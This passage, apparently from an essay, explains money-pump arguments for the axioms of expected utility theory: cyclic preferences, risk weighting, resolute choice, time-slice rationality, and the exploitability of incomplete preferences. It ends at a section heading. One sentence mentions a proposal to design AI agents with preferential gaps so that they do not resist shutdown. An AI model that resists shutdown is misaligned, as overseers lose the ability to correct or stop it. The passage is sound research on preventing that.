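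Gustafsson shows that this difference matters using a deliberately implausible theory in which every outcome is good, neutral or cancelling. The value of a prospect is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or zero if the result is negative. A good outcome is therefore better than a neutral one, but an even chance of a good or a cancelling outcome is worth zero, as is an even chance of a neutral or a cancelling one. The theory isn't expected utility theory, even though it satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity and never reverses a preference in the way the pump exploits.

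To exploit an agent that is indifferent between the mixtures, Gustafsson first makes A slightly worse, but only so much that the agent still prefers it to B. By a dominance principle, the mixture with the worsened A is worse than the mixture with A and so, by transitivity, worse than the mixture with B. This is the reversal that the pump requires. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the mixtures, the argument also requires completeness. The argument for the weaker form of independence requires none of these three assumptions.

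### Why expected utility maximisers agree with themselves

An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would also accept the gamble for $5M, which it values at 10/11 × 2 ≈ 1.82. Before the draw, it values leaving the offer open at 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.82 ≈ 1.09, so it would not choose to rule the offer out.

The same reasoning works for any finite decision tree. Suppose a plan reaches some choice point with probability q. If the agent updates its beliefs by conditionalization, the plan's expected utility is q times the expected utility of what follows from that point, plus a contribution from the branches that don't reach it. Changing what the agent does from that point on affects only the first term. So if q is above zero, a change improves the plan as judged from that point if and only if it improves the plan as judged from the start.

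An agent can therefore work backwards from the last choices, taking the best option at each, and arrive at a plan that no other plan beats in expected utility. A plan that was better in some state of positive probability and worse in none would have a higher expected utility, so the agent's plan cannot be dominated in this way. The argument assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same and that there is a last choice to start from.

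Risk weighting breaks this link between the two judgements because the weight of an improvement depends on the whole prospect. Once the agent knows the ticket is between 1 and 11, losing the $1M is a 1/11 risk in a gamble with good odds. Before the draw, the possibility of the same loss would make an otherwise certain gain uncertain.

### Hammond's derivation

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, worked in the other direction, deriving the axioms from requirements on behaviour in decision trees. In outline, his main assumptions are:

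- In every finite tree, the agent finds at least one course of action acceptable.
- In the later part of a tree, the agent behaves as it would if that part were the whole tree.
- Which results the agent accepts depends only on which results the tree makes available, and not on the order of choices and chance events. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

To derive independence, suppose an agent chooses A over B. In one tree, a chance event leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. By the second assumption, the agent chooses A if it reaches that choice, so at the start it faces a prospect of A with probability p and C otherwise. In another tree, it chooses directly between that prospect and one of B with probability p and C otherwise. Both trees offer the same two prospects, so by the third assumption the agent must again choose the one with A.

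Transitivity follows in a similar way. Suppose the pizza customer, who prefers onion to pineapple, picks pineapple when choosing from all three toppings at once. Now suppose a decision tree offers mushroom first, then a choice between pineapple and onion if the customer declines it. The customer never ends up with pineapple in this tree, so the result depends on the order of the choices, which the third assumption forbids. If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the agent must maximise expected utility.

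The risk-weighted agent violates the third assumption. In a direct choice it chooses lottery 1 over lottery 2, but if it can't rule out the later offer, it ends up with lottery 2 even though lottery 1 was available.

Hammond's first assumption easily gives him completeness, because he derives preferences from choices, which leaves no room for preferential gaps. In a later paper, he replaces these conditions with prerationality, which he connects with avoiding regrettable consequences. He proves that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict version of one of Savage's principles. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises the original derivation but proposes a related argument in the style of a Dutch book over time.

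The derivation proves that the assumptions imply independence, but not that everyone who violates independence can be exploited, because an agent might reject one of the assumptions and still avoid losses. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, for example, deny that choices in the later part of a decision tree should be independent of the rest of the tree.

Buchak's theory shows that one can drop independence and keep a complete, transitive and continuous ranking. Some critics compare independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other postulates before discovering consistent geometries without it. This comparison doesn't address the pumps, which concern what happens when someone acts on a ranking that violates independence.

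Ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, is weak evidence against the independence axiom, although critics also cite it as a successful theory without independence. It recommends maximising the long-run growth rate of one's wealth. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses compound, and expected wealth when they add up. Both are expected utility rules, and someone who bets differently when the bets start to compound has not necessarily changed their ranking of any two prospects for their final wealth.

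### Starting from a certain sum

Economists had long repeated the claim that an agent that violates independence could be led to "make book" against itself, but Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, found no written proof. He imagined an outsider who knows the agent's preferences, presents its risks in stages, and offers at each stage to exchange the remaining risk for something the agent likes at least as much.

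Green proved that an agent that satisfies independence never ends up with a stochastically dominated prospect in this way. If an agent violates independence, there is some risky starting position from which the outsider can profit with no chance of a loss. As in the two-penny switch, the outsider charges the agent to exchange one part of its gamble, waits to see whether that part comes into play, and then exchanges it back.

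If the agent starts with a guaranteed sum, however, Green found that a weaker condition than independence is enough to protect it. Its preferences need only be quasi-convex, meaning that it never prefers a random mixture of two prospects to both of them. Without this condition, the outsider can sell the agent a mixture and then, once chance has selected one of the two prospects, buy that prospect back for less than the agent paid.

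Green concluded that he had a strong argument for quasi-convexity but only a qualified one for independence. An agent with quasi-convex preferences is at risk only if it starts from one of the vulnerable positions, and the outsider can guarantee a profit only by observing how the agent's initial gamble turns out.

The agent with r(p) = p² has quasi-convex preferences, so by Green's result it should be safe when it starts with $1M for certain, yet it paid a penny to avoid the offer. The two results are compatible because Green's agent judges each exchange as it comes, without predicting later ones, and so would see no reason to pay the penny. It might then accept the gamble for $5M, but it would end up with lottery 2, which a certain $1M does not dominate. Foresight protects people from the two-penny switch, but it also leads the agent with r(p) = p² to pay the penny in the other pump.

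### Is it irrational to avoid information?

We can also describe the penny as a payment to avoid information. Suppose the agent can decide whether to take the gamble on tickets 1–11 either before or after learning whether its ticket is one of those. If it decides before, it keeps the $1M, because lottery 1 scores higher than lottery 2. If it decides after, it takes the gamble whenever its ticket is one of those, so it faces lottery 2. It would therefore pay not to find out. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence leads to some situation in which the agent avoids information. An expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid information that it could use in a later choice, since it could always ignore the information.

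Buchak accepts this consequence. Evidence can lead someone to a choice that turns out worse than the one they would have made without it, and she thinks a person who gives extra weight to bad results may reasonably refuse the evidence to avoid that risk. In the example, learning about the ticket creates a 1% risk of ending up with nothing.

This fairly describes how things look to the agent before the draw. But the agent could learn about the ticket and still keep the $1M, so the risk comes entirely from what it would then prefer. Its payment may be sensible given those preferences, as Mr. S.'s was when he paid to keep his professorship. The dispute is over whether foreseeable disagreement with one's later self is a defect when one's tastes and memory will stay the same.

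An agent might avoid the disagreement by working backwards from the end of a staged gamble. It would score the later gamble at 1.653 and treat that as the utility of a prize. Leaving the offer open is then worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.653 ≈ 1.008, so the agent keeps its penny. But it values the same chances at only 0.9901 when they come as a single lottery. It therefore cares about the stages in which it learns the result, even when the prizes and probabilities are the same.

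Arguments for independence usually rule this out from the start. In *Commentaries on "Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information"* (1989), Sobel points out that Wakker's defence concerns a formal set-up in which a mixture of lotteries is the lottery one gets by multiplying out the probabilities. People don't always treat gambles that way. In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (2010), Dillenberger cites experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolved gradually, whereas the agent in the example prefers the staged version.

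### A preference for fairness

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects independence because he thinks a decision may have to be fair to several sets of interests, rather than out of caution. He proposes combining their expected utilities with a geometric average, which amounts to multiplying them if they have equal weight.

His example is a couple deciding where to live. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the wife values Atlanta at 3 and Boston at 1, while the husband values Atlanta at 1 and Boston at 4. They choose the city with the higher product, which is Boston, at 4 to Atlanta's 3. Now suppose the husband has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, and they will move there if he gets it. He values California at 10 and she values it at 1. They need a plan in case he doesn't get the job.

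| If he doesn't get the job | Her expected utility | His expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.48 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 8.8 | 8.80 |

They plan to move to Atlanta, because the likely move to California already favours him. This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference. They would also rather toss a coin between Atlanta and Boston than choose either city, because the toss gives them expected utilities of 2 and 2.5, for a product of 5. This means their preferences are not quasi-convex, so Green's argument suggests that someone could exploit them even if they start with a sure outcome.

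The difficulty comes if the husband doesn't get the job. Considering only what can still happen, Boston is again the better choice, and he could suggest that they go there after all. Garrabrant answers that the couple can keep caring about a possibility even after learning that it didn't happen. They can go to Atlanta because the plan was fair when they made it, even though California is no longer an option.

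## Can an agent escape exploitation by sticking to a plan?

The pumps described so far work on agents that decide afresh at each offer. An agent that knows all the offers in advance could instead pick a plan that no other plan dominates and carry it out. Its result would then be undominated too, however unusual its preferences. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this policy in the 1980s under the name resolute choice. A resolute agent follows the plan it has adopted even where it would have chosen differently without it.

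Mr. S., who has cyclic preferences about the three professorships, can use this policy against the upfront pump, in which he paid $25 at the first offer. This time he plans to refuse every offer. When the third offer comes, he would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, but he refuses as planned and keeps the full professorship without paying anything. He could equally have planned to take one of the other jobs, also without paying the $25, since he prefers some other result to each of the three.

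Resolute choice also helps the cautious agent from the last section, which held $1M and paid a penny to rule out a later offer of a gamble for $5M. Its preferred plan was to leave the offer open and then decline it, but it knew it would not follow through. If it is resolute, it keeps the penny and declines the gamble, even though by then it prefers the gamble. Whichever ticket comes up, the resolute agent has a penny more than a sophisticated agent with the same attitude to risk. McClennen took such comparisons as an argument for being resolute.

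### Are lost options sunk costs?

Money-pump arguments exclude this defence by assuming separability, the principle that what is rational at a point of choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Suppose Mr. S. has refused the first two offers. He can now be an assistant professor or a full one, and he prefers to be an assistant professor. Neither his plan nor his earlier chance of the associate job makes the remaining jobs any better or worse. If he let either of them decide his choice, he would be like someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Defenders of separability regard lost options as sunk costs, like the price of the ticket, which he can't recover by staying.

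Resolute choice can also make an agent treat identical offers differently. Two people might each have $1M and the same cautious attitude to risk. One is offered the gamble because ticket 7 came up, and declines because of an earlier plan. The other, who had no earlier plan, gets the same offer and accepts. Their money, odds and preferences are the same, so it is hard to see why they should choose differently.

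The economist Mark Machina thought there could be a reason. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he argued that a risk someone has already run can still affect what they want, even if the bad result never happened, just as what you had for lunch can affect what you want for dinner.

In his best-known example, which Gustafsson retells, a mother has a single treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either one outright. This violates independence, under which a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both. The coin lands heads, so Abigail should get the treat. If only the future mattered, the mother would now face her original choice again, and she would want to toss the coin again after every toss. Instead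 she gives Abigail the treat, which seems rational.

When ticket 7 comes up, the cautious agent can similarly judge each remaining option as part of the whole gamble it faced at the start. Keeping the money completes lottery 1, and accepting the offer completes lottery 2, which the agent likes less. It therefore prefers to decline, and it can follow the best plan without acting against its preferences.

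Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so her outcomes are not just "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat". Abigail getting it after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once we describe the outcomes this way, the mother no longer violates independence, and she can ignore lost options. (How finely one may divide outcomes is a problem for the axioms in general.)

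This reply seems right about the mother, and it weakens the analogy with the cautious agent. Benjamin had a claim to the treat, and the toss gave him a fair chance, so the past affects what his mother would be doing to him now. Nothing similar is true of tickets 12–100. Machina has to hold that the agent's earlier chance of drawing one of them is itself a reason to refuse an otherwise attractive gamble, and the mother's case does little to support that.

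### Why would the agent keep to the plan?

Mr. S. prefers to accept the third offer, so a defender of resolute choice needs to explain how he comes to refuse it. Gustafsson finds six explanations in the literature and argues that none of them successfully defends cyclic preferences.

The simplest is that Mr. S. acts against his preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the outcomes already include everything Mr. S. cares about, and all things considered he prefers the assistant professorship. David Gauthier suggested that an agent still has a reason to carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The cautious agent, for example, would have paid the penny if it hadn't planned to decline the gamble. But when the offer comes, it has already saved the penny, and declining would only make it miss a gamble it prefers.

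*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) suggests a better reply, which depends on whether an agent values prospects in their own right or only for the outcomes they may lead to. If the cautious agent values safe prospects in their own right, it paid the penny for something it wanted, so it is hard to call the payment irrational. If it cares only about outcomes, its ranking of prospects is just a means of getting them, and it can ignore the ranking when following it would cost a penny in every state. This is a good defence of the cautious agent, but it doesn't help Mr. S., whose preferences are between jobs he would have for certain.

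McClennen's own explanation was that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. On this account, once Mr. S. plans to refuse everything, he prefers the full professorship to the other jobs. Gustafsson thinks this supports the money-pump argument, since Mr. S. avoids the loss only by giving up the cyclic preferences that the argument is meant to show are irrational. Even if he gives them up only while the plan lasts, they don't guide his choices in the situations the argument is about.

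Gustafsson also objects that changing one's preferences is an extra option, which we should add to the decision tree. An exploiter could then make that option expensive. If it costs Mr. S. more than $25 to change his preferences, he will prefer to pay the head. Rabinowicz doesn't think that resolute agents need an extra option. They can abandon the plan at any offer, and they keep to it by making one choice after another. However, he sees keeping to the plan as a form of self-control, which is useful but not rationally required. In his view, whether an action is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it acts, not on how well the action fits into a longer series.

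A third possibility is that adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate from it. People can usually still break the plans they make, though. Odysseus needed a rope to keep him at the mast, and sailing past the Sirens with the rope was a different option from sailing past without it. An agent that was always bound to its plans in this way would be safe from money pumps. But given preferential invulnerability, Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the agent isn't bound.

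The agent might also have a second-order preference for being steadfast, that is, a preference about its own conduct. Gustafsson answers that the axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences, which already include any wish to be steadfast. On this view, the third offer is a choice between "full professor, having kept to the plan" and "assistant professor, having broken it", so Mr. S. can prefer to refuse it.

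Gustafsson accepts that such a preference would block the pump but thinks it irrational. Mr. S.'s reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the third offer, and having made it is not itself a reason to follow it. Mr. S. might instead care about not being pumped. But once he has refused to pay the $25, the head can no longer pump him, so this concern gives him no reason to refuse the later offers. He would accept the associate professorship, and he can predict this at the start. He therefore can't expect to end up with the full professorship for free, and it makes no sense to refuse to pay for it just because he could once have had it for free.

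Here Gustafsson relies on a substantial view about what people can reasonably care about. Robert Nozick denied that we should always ignore sunk costs, and many people take some pride in finishing what they start. If these concerns are reasonable, an agent who has them can refuse the third offer without acting against its preferences.

Under the remaining version, agents should follow a plan unless they prefer to deviate from it. This version matters for agents with preferential gaps, but it doesn't help Mr. S., because he prefers to deviate.

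### Treating your future self as someone else

Time-slice rationality is a very different objection to money pumps. Hedden argues in *Time-slice rationality* that when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between that person today and that person tomorrow is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Lenman reviews Hedden's book on the subject in *Reasons without Humans* and identifies two main claims. One is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The other is that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss has defended a similar position about belief.

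*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) illustrates this for sequences of choices with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither gift than both. But at 20 he prefers to sign regardless of what he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to give regardless of what he did earlier, so he makes both gifts.

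Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. We don't usually conclude that either prisoner has irrational preferences, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't conclude this about the nobleman at either age.

Hedden's argument depends on what counts as an option. Suppose a hiker could ford a fast-flowing creek but seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, so what we ought to do must depend on what we believe we control. Hedden concludes that an agent's options at any time are just the decisions it can make at that time. If the nobleman believes at 20 that he can bind his older self, he should decide to make only the left-wing gift, and it would be irrational to sign the contract and leave the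 later gift undecided. If he doesn't believe this, he can make both gifts without ever making an irrational decision.

Mr. S. is in a similar position at the first offer. If he expects to break any resolution to refuse every offer, his best choice is to pay the $25. Gustafsson accepts this and blames Mr. S.'s preferences, which, unlike the nobleman's, never change. But we can't identify what went wrong from the bad result alone. Hedden notes that one could instead blame the agent's inability to bind itself, and he thinks that in some cases nothing is wrong with the agent.

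Hedden still thinks that cyclic preferences are irrational, for a reason that has nothing to do with trades. If the pizza customer's preferences are all supported by reasons, the customer must have more reason to want onion than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion. That is impossible, because "more" is transitive. Temkin and Rachels would presumably reject this argument, since they deny that "better than" is transitive. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't apply to the cautious agent, whose preferences aren't cyclic.

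Hedden's view conflicts with conditionalization as well as with Reflection, so anyone who accepts it must give up the usual rule for learning or find a replacement that concerns only a single time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality does include at least one requirement over time, to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Someone who has decided to spend August in Lisbon, for example, must at some point work out how to get there. Abelard Podgorski objects that we judge whether people reason rationally, and reasoning takes time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden thinks that this might justify some requirements on processes such as reasoning, but only ones that derive from requirements that apply at a single moment.

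DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view to argue that rational agents needn't make choices that fit together over time. It presents the view as an account of what it means to "win". On this account, the resolute agent's extra penny doesn't prove that resoluteness is rational. When the ticket comes up, declining the gamble is a sacrifice for a plan that the agent no longer has any reason to follow.

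### Preferences or plans?

A money-pump argument has two steps that are in some tension. To predict what the agent will do at each offer, we have to ignore the options it has lost. But to criticise the result, we have to compare it with a plan the agent could have followed from the start. McClennen and Machina don't accept that lost options are irrelevant, and Hedden doesn't accept that a bad series of choices shows any irrationality.

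Gustafsson accepts both steps without contradiction by holding that rational preferences should never stop an agent from keeping what it could have had for free. On this view, coherence constrains an agent's preferences at each moment, and the cautious agent's attitude to risk is irrational.

If options that are no longer available can still matter to a choice, coherence constrains only plans. The agent has to choose an undominated plan and carry it out, but it can rank prospects in many different ways. It can weight risks as the cautious agent does, because that weighting never leads it to pick a stochastically dominated plan. If Hedden is right, a loss spread over several choices is not evidence against the agent's preferences or its plans. Any case for the axioms then has to rest on a defect at a single time, such as giving the same promise of $1 two different values.

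Sticking to a plan protects the cautious agent better than it protects Mr. S. The cautious agent knows which plan it likes best and only has to carry it out. Mr. S. has no favourite plan, however resolute he is, because whichever job he plans to take, he would rather have planned to take a different one.

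## Incomplete preferences: can they be exploited?

Unlike Mr. S., someone with a preferential gap may find several plans acceptable and prefer none of them to the others. Completeness rules out such gaps, so a coherence argument for expected utility needs to show that they are irrational.

### Telling a gap from indifference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes an agent who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and who prefers neither to the other. We can test whether the agent is indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg. Someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollars would take the larger pile if one grew to eleven. But the agent may still not prefer the egg with the extra dollar to the album, and in that case they have a preferential gap. In general, any sweetening or souring of one option, however small, breaks indifference, but a small one need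 not break a preferential gap.

Gaps can also arise between gambles. In an example by the economist Robert Aumann, you prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the lottery will probably give you coffee, and you prefer the lottery if it will probably give you tea. You might have a gap over a range of probabilities instead of switching at an exact one.

The test also shows that gaps are possible even if preferences are only dispositions to choose. An agent always has to choose something, but suppose it sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album. If we add a dollar to the egg and the agent still sometimes takes the album, indifference doesn't explain the pattern.

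The sweetening test, like the argument for full transitivity, rests on the assumption that any small change in value breaks a tie. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) treat the test as one of three related arguments and derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that these arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

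Having a gap is also different from not having thought about a question. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them. He compares this to a calculator, which has a method for working out any sum we enter but doesn't store every sum. On this view, completeness requires only that comparing any two options would produce a ranking or a tie, even if the agent has never compared them.

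### A loss that the agent can avoid

Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump against gaps in 1997. The agent starts with the egg. An exploiter offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept the first offer. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would refuse the second offer, because it would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar.

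This is the single-souring money pump. It is non-forcing because the agent could refuse either offer without acting against any of its preferences. If the agent stops after the first swap, the exploiter has only traded an album for an egg.

Pettigrew thought that credences are irrational if they merely permit a sure loss, and one could apply the same standard to preferential gaps. But preferential invulnerability, the principle behind Gustafsson's other arguments, rules out only preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally. Gustafsson therefore looks for a money pump in which the agent has no acceptable alternative to paying.

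### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson first argues that an agent with a gap must refuse the first offer in Chang's pump:

1. Accepting both offers is irrational, since the agent ends up with a soured version of something it could have kept.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice.
3. Accepting the second offer is not irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, and by separability nothing else matters at that point.
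4. So if the agent accepts both offers, its mistake is accepting the first.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. Accepting the first offer is therefore irrational even if the agent would have stopped at the album.

Under the resulting principle of precaution, the agent should keep the egg, because the first swap can lead to something worse than the egg but can't lead to anything the agent prefers to it. The principle protects the agent from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build another pump.

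Suppose the agent again starts with the egg, and that a difference of one or two dollars wouldn't make it prefer either the egg or the album to the other. The exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping if the agent accepts one. The first is to keep the egg for $1, and the second is to keep it for $2. The third is to trade the egg for the album, and the fourth is to trade the egg and $1 for the album. If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the egg for free. As before, the agent reasons backwards.

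| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Album, minus $1 | Egg | Either |
| Third | Album | Egg, or album minus $1 | Accept |
| Second | Egg, minus $2 | Album | Either |
| First | Egg, minus $1 | Egg minus $2, or album | Accept |

At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap, so it might choose either way. At the third offer, refusing could leave it with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album. Precaution therefore requires it to accept. At the second offer, it has a gap between the egg minus $2 and the album, so it might choose either way. At the first offer, refusing could lead it to pay $2 and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1, so the agent pays a dollar at once. Gustafsson adds that repeating the scheme with gradually changing payments could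 make the agent give up a large sum.

Most of the assumptions are the same as in the pump against cyclic preferences, including backward induction, separability and preferential invulnerability. Gustafsson adds five:

- Some souring of at least one of the two options leaves the gap in place. He treats this as part of what a gap is, since otherwise a gap would have no practical consequences that indifference lacks.
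- If a gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.
- It is irrational to pass up an option and then choose a soured version of it.
- An irrational series of choices includes an irrational choice, provided that the agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational.
- The rationality of a choice does not depend on what the agent will actually choose later.

The last three are needed only to derive the principle of precaution, so one could assume that principle directly instead.

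Rabinowicz disputes the fourth assumption. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. Both place the egg above the egg minus a dollar, but the first has the album at the top and the second has it at the bottom. Swapping the egg for the album is an improvement according to the first ranking, and swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar is an improvement according to the second. Together, the swaps leave the agent worse off according to both rankings, so the series seems irrational although each swap is defensible.

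Gustafsson replies that the agent in this example doesn't look ahead. Rabinowicz suggests changing the example so that the agent confidently but wrongly expects to stop at the album. Gustafsson also replies that a ban that applies only to the series as a whole would never guide the agent away from completing it, because people choose at particular moments. If the ban made the second swap irrational, the series would include an irrational choice after all.

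### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley proposes a rule that does guide the agent at the second swap. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option must not later choose anything it likes less than that option. He offers the rule in reply to the claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated choices.

In Chang's pump, an agent that follows the rule may take the album, but it won't then accept the egg minus a dollar, because it has already turned down the egg. In the Precaution Money Pump, it can safely refuse the first offer. It won't pay $2 for the egg after declining to pay $1, and if it later declines the album, it won't accept the album minus a dollar, so it ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing. If it can predict this, even precaution favours refusing the first offer, since refusing might leave it with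 the egg for free and can't leave it with anything worse than the egg minus a dollar.

An agent with incomplete preferences can sometimes avoid exploitation without acting against any preference. Suppose it knows every offer in advance, there are finitely many offers, chance plays no part, and its strict preferences contain no cycles. Then it can plan to reach a result to which it prefers no other reachable result. At every later choice, the results still available were all available at the start, so it still prefers none of them to the planned one. It can therefore complete the plan without choosing against its preferences, and it won't end up with anything worse than an option it turned down. Mr. S. can't use this method, because whichever of the three jobs he plans to take, he prefers another of them.

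Thornley's own proof uses backward induction and assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Suppose an agent turns down X and later chooses between Y and Z. The rule could require the agent to choose against its preferences only if it forbade Y and allowed Z while the agent preferred Y to Z. But if the rule forbids Y, the agent prefers X to Y and, by transitivity, X to Z. The agent would then have foreseen that both later options were worse than X, and would have kept X.

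An agent could give up the egg for the album and then unexpectedly have to choose between two things it likes less than the egg. The rule would forbid both. However, Thornley notes that a loss an agent could not foresee need not indicate a defect in its preferences.

Simpler rules can protect an agent from paying but make it miss gains. Suppose an agent with incomplete preferences has several utility functions and refuses any trade that lowers its score on any of them. It never gives up the egg for the album, so Chang's pump can't exploit it. But if the exploiter would next have offered the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent has missed a free dollar.

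Thornley's Caprice Rule deals with both cases by comparing whole series of trades. It forbids a series if another available series leads to a result that scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the series that remain. When the egg plus a dollar is available, the rule forbids keeping the plain egg, so the agent swaps the egg for the album and then either stops or takes the egg plus a dollar. The Caprice Rule also implies the rule about options already turned down.

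### What Petersen proves

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general version of the policy. Petersen wrote the paper partly to support Thornley's separate proposal to design AI agents with preferential gaps so that they don't resist being shut down.

The work builds on Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. For agents who meet this condition, he proposes a choice rule called Strong Maximality. The rule first removes every option to which the agent prefers another, then any option the agent considers exactly as good as one already removed. Suppose someone prefers the egg to a painting, is indifferent between the painting and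 a vase, and can't compare the vase with the egg. The rule removes the painting and then the vase.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. At each point, the agent chooses from the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences, avoiding any that were dominated by a plan that was available earlier. The second step only selects among plans that are already acceptable, so the rule never requires the agent to act against a preference.

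Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences would merely permit it to. The results assume Suzumura consistency and differ according to how the agent looks ahead:

- A myopic agent that uses Strong Maximality can't be forced into a sure loss if there is no uncertainty. It might still wander into one that its preferences permit.
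- A naive agent, which picks a plan without asking whether it will keep to it, is invulnerable under Dynamic Strong Maximality if there is no uncertainty. The result extends to uncertain cases as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- A sophisticated agent, which uses backward induction, can still end up with a dominated result under ordinary Strong Maximality. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality it is invulnerable, with or without uncertainty, even if the probability of an event depends on its later plans.

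Backward induction alone doesn't predict what an agent will do when neither option is better, so Petersen supplements it with a procedure by Rabinowicz. The procedure solves the problem separately for each way the agent might choose at such a point, and the agent then picks its favourite solution.

For cases involving uncertainty, Petersen also assumes stable preferences, precise credences, and a set of utility functions that together represent the agent's preferences. These results therefore don't apply to the cautious agent who weights risks by r(p) = p², whose problem was that its preferences violated independence, not that they were incomplete.

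The first result doesn't contradict the Precaution Money Pump, which is supposed to be forcing, because the preferences in that pump don't require the agent to pay. They allow either choice at two of the four offers, and only the principle of precaution gives the agent a reason to pay. The dispute is therefore about whether rationality requires precaution from an agent that follows a rule like Petersen's.

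### Is a declined option a sunk cost?

Gustafsson considers a policy of this kind, the "Conservative Approach", under which agents follow a plan unless they prefer not to. He agrees that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but he doesn't think it does.

Suppose the agent planned to refuse all four offers and has now reached the last one. It can keep the egg or take the album minus a dollar. When it made the plan, it did not prefer the egg to the album minus a dollar. Its only objection to taking the album minus a dollar was that it could get the album for free, which is no longer possible. Gustafsson concludes that taking the album minus a dollar isn't irrational. Doing so makes the earlier refusal of the album look foolish, but the agent can't undo that refusal, so it shouldn't affect the choice now. A rule that still forbids the choice violates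 separability.

The charge of honouring sunk costs is weaker here than it was against Mr. S. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive gives up an evening they would have enjoyed more, but an agent with a gap in its preferences gives up nothing it prefers. It has to pick between the egg and the album minus a dollar somehow, and nobody would object if it tossed a coin or always took the option on the left. Choosing based on the offers it remembers is no worse by its current preferences, and it prevents a loss.

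Gustafsson could accept that the agent may follow the rule. His argument depends only on the claim that the agent may also break it, because precaution concerns what a rational agent might do later, not what this agent will do. He considers an agent that is certain it will break the tie in the safe direction, and replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. This is true of the derivation, but it makes the conclusion harder to accept. An agent that is certain it would never pay $2 for the egg must still pay $1 to rule out the possibility. It seems more reasonable to doubt one of the principles behind precaution than to believe that rationality requires this payment.

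An online essay, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that separability treats agents as though they could not remember their earlier choices. That overstates what the principle implies, since an agent can remember an option and still think it irrelevant. The better objection is that using a memory to break a tie can be harmless. Thornley also doesn't need to show that rationality requires the rule. He asks whether capable agents with incomplete preferences will end up with dominated results, and agents that follow the rule won't.

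### The holiday puzzle

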